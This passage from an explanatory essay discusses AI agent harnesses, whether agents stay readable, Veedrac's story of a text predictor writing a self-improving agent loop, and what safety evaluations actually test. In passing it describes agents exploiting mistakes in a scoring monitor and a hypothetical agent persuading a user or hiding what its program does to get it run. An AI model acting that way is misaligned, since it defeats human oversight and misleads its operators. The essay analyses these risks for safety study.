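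Christiano also worried about an *overhang*, a stock of easy improvements left unused because few people have worked on harnesses. Capability could jump when investment arrived. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because some easy gains would already have been made. He also guessed that a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers could study more powerful systems. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, since $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. He was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents but tentatively guessed that it was positive. He still strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately speeding them up to improve safety.

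Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that agents were unlikely to stay readable. He said that breaking tasks into parts barely improved the performance of models at the time, and that Auto-GPT, a popular harness of this kind, didn't work. He expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would move the planning into the weights. Such agents would be hard to inspect, and he thought this was among the worst ways to build AI if the aim was to make it easy to align.

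Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well and did worse when its designers removed parts of the harness. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result mostly through training, with a much simpler harness. Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked.

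Habryka's forecast has held up better. Developers now train their leading models to reason at length and use tools. Simple harnesses get strong results with Opus 4.5, as one would expect if training now gives models many of the abilities that harnesses used to supply.

Trained agents are still partly readable. People could follow GPT-6 Astra's game notes and the code of its maze solvers. Christiano was right that agents would keep using language and human tools. But these visible steps leave out part of what the system does. With the adapter, for example, Astra also relied on stored reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't read.

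None of this tests Christiano's claim about two systems of equal capability. Testing it would require building one system with weak weights and an elaborate, readable harness and another with strong weights and a simple harness, then comparing how often each did something its operators would have forbidden. His argument also depends on people being able to judge the steps. One commenter pointed out that if another model scores each proposed action, the agent may choose actions that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Even accurate judgements of every step could miss a harm that appears only when the steps are combined.

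### A harmful plan without an agent in the weights

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about how such a combination might arise. The title compares highly optimised answers to a tiger and agents to the teeth with which it does damage. The argument runs as follows:

1. The weights are only a text predictor. It has no wants, no memory between runs and no ability to plan beyond about ten seconds' worth of human thought, and training never rewarded it for gathering resources.
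2. The predictor is extremely good at answering questions. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, receives the obvious advice to buy them online, and asks for a better way.
3. The predictor answers with a short program. The program asks the model for a list of ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. To write this, the predictor needs to know what language models can do, but it needs no hidden motive.
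4. If the user runs the program, the loop supplies the persistence and memory that the weights lack. Some copies of the model may add error handling, a shared database and better coordination, until the system is improving itself.
5. A system that pursues paperclips this effectively could do catastrophic harm, although neither the weights nor the user had a harmful aim.

In the main version of the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The developer had checked the weights for agency and correctly found none, but the check didn't cover the system that the weights, program and user could form together.

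The removal rule gives full credit to each of the weights, the program and the user's decision to run it, because removing any one of them would prevent the harm. This is useful for prevention, because one reliable barrier is enough. But the user's judgement is a weak barrier when there are many users. If 100,000 people received such a program and each had a one in 10,000 chance of running it, about ten would run it on average. If they decided independently, the chance that nobody ran it would be about one in 22,000.

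The weakest step in the argument is the move from a short program to a system that improves itself. If success required 200 steps in a row, each with a 98 per cent chance of working, the whole sequence would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. Veedrac acknowledges that code is fragile and that a lot would have to go right, but adds that the system tries many branches and only one has to survive. With 200 independent branches, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 97 per cent. But branches that use the same weights are likely to make the same mistakes, so the true figure could be far lower, and the story gives no basis for choosing one.

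The first commenter on the post objects that Veedrac started from an intuition and presented it as an argument. The commenter takes the post to imply that agency and optimisation power are unrelated, and calls this clearly false under any reasonable definitions. This criticism is fair if Veedrac means that agency doesn't matter, since the harm in the story happens only after the loop makes the predictor part of an agent. It is weaker against the narrower claim that weights which aren't an agent can be part of a system that is.

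Another objection is that an agent in the weights would still be more dangerous than a predictor. An agent that wanted its program to run might try to persuade the user, hide what the program did or wait for a less careful user. The predictor does none of these things, so a sensible user can stop the program by declining to run it. Veedrac accepts that one would not expect an agent to be so easy to stop. A highly optimised answer can also be harmless, like a precise measurement, so the danger depends on what the user asks for as well as on how good the answer is.

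The post's opening premise no longer describes the leading products, because developers now train models to act over many steps and supply the loop themselves. Going from answering to acting is therefore much easier than in the story. The narrower claim still matters for anyone who releases weights without a harness, because a test of the weights alone could show no ability to pursue a long plan, even though a user could add that ability in an afternoon.

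### The unit that safety assessments cover

Some developers and evaluators already test more than the weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get from a model, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. This setup is good for judging the risk from theft or misuse, because it assumes a capable operator and no working safeguards. It would overstate the danger from an ordinary customer, who lacks that skill and faces working safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers both general-purpose models and the systems that people build with them, so it covers more than the EU's threshold does.

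Even a test in a good harness gives only a lower bound on what the weights could do. According to Starace, METR treats its time-horizon estimates as lower bounds, and its researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models but less on the others. Criminals or a foreign government with more time might get more from the same weights. Starace also cites an audit of 4,766 published evaluations, which found that the typical one lagged the frontier by 10.85 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch estimates that the best models gain about 15 points a year, so a reader who took the typical evaluation as a description of current capability would be roughly nine months out of date.

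Evaluators can report results for a different unit from the one they test. In 2023, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude inside several agents and reported how many agents completed each task. A commenter on a post by Christiano had worried that developers would compete for the best score, and the team replied that its format made models harder to compare. Readers can still learn from this format whether any tested combination of model and agent could do something dangerous, but not which model's weights a thief would most want to steal.

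For some risks the relevant unit is an entire organisation. Anthropic decided in July that Claude Opus 5 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The decision was about a single model, but how much a model speeds up research also depends on the company's internal harnesses and how well its staff use them. Better internal tools could therefore take Anthropic past the threshold months later, even with the same weights.
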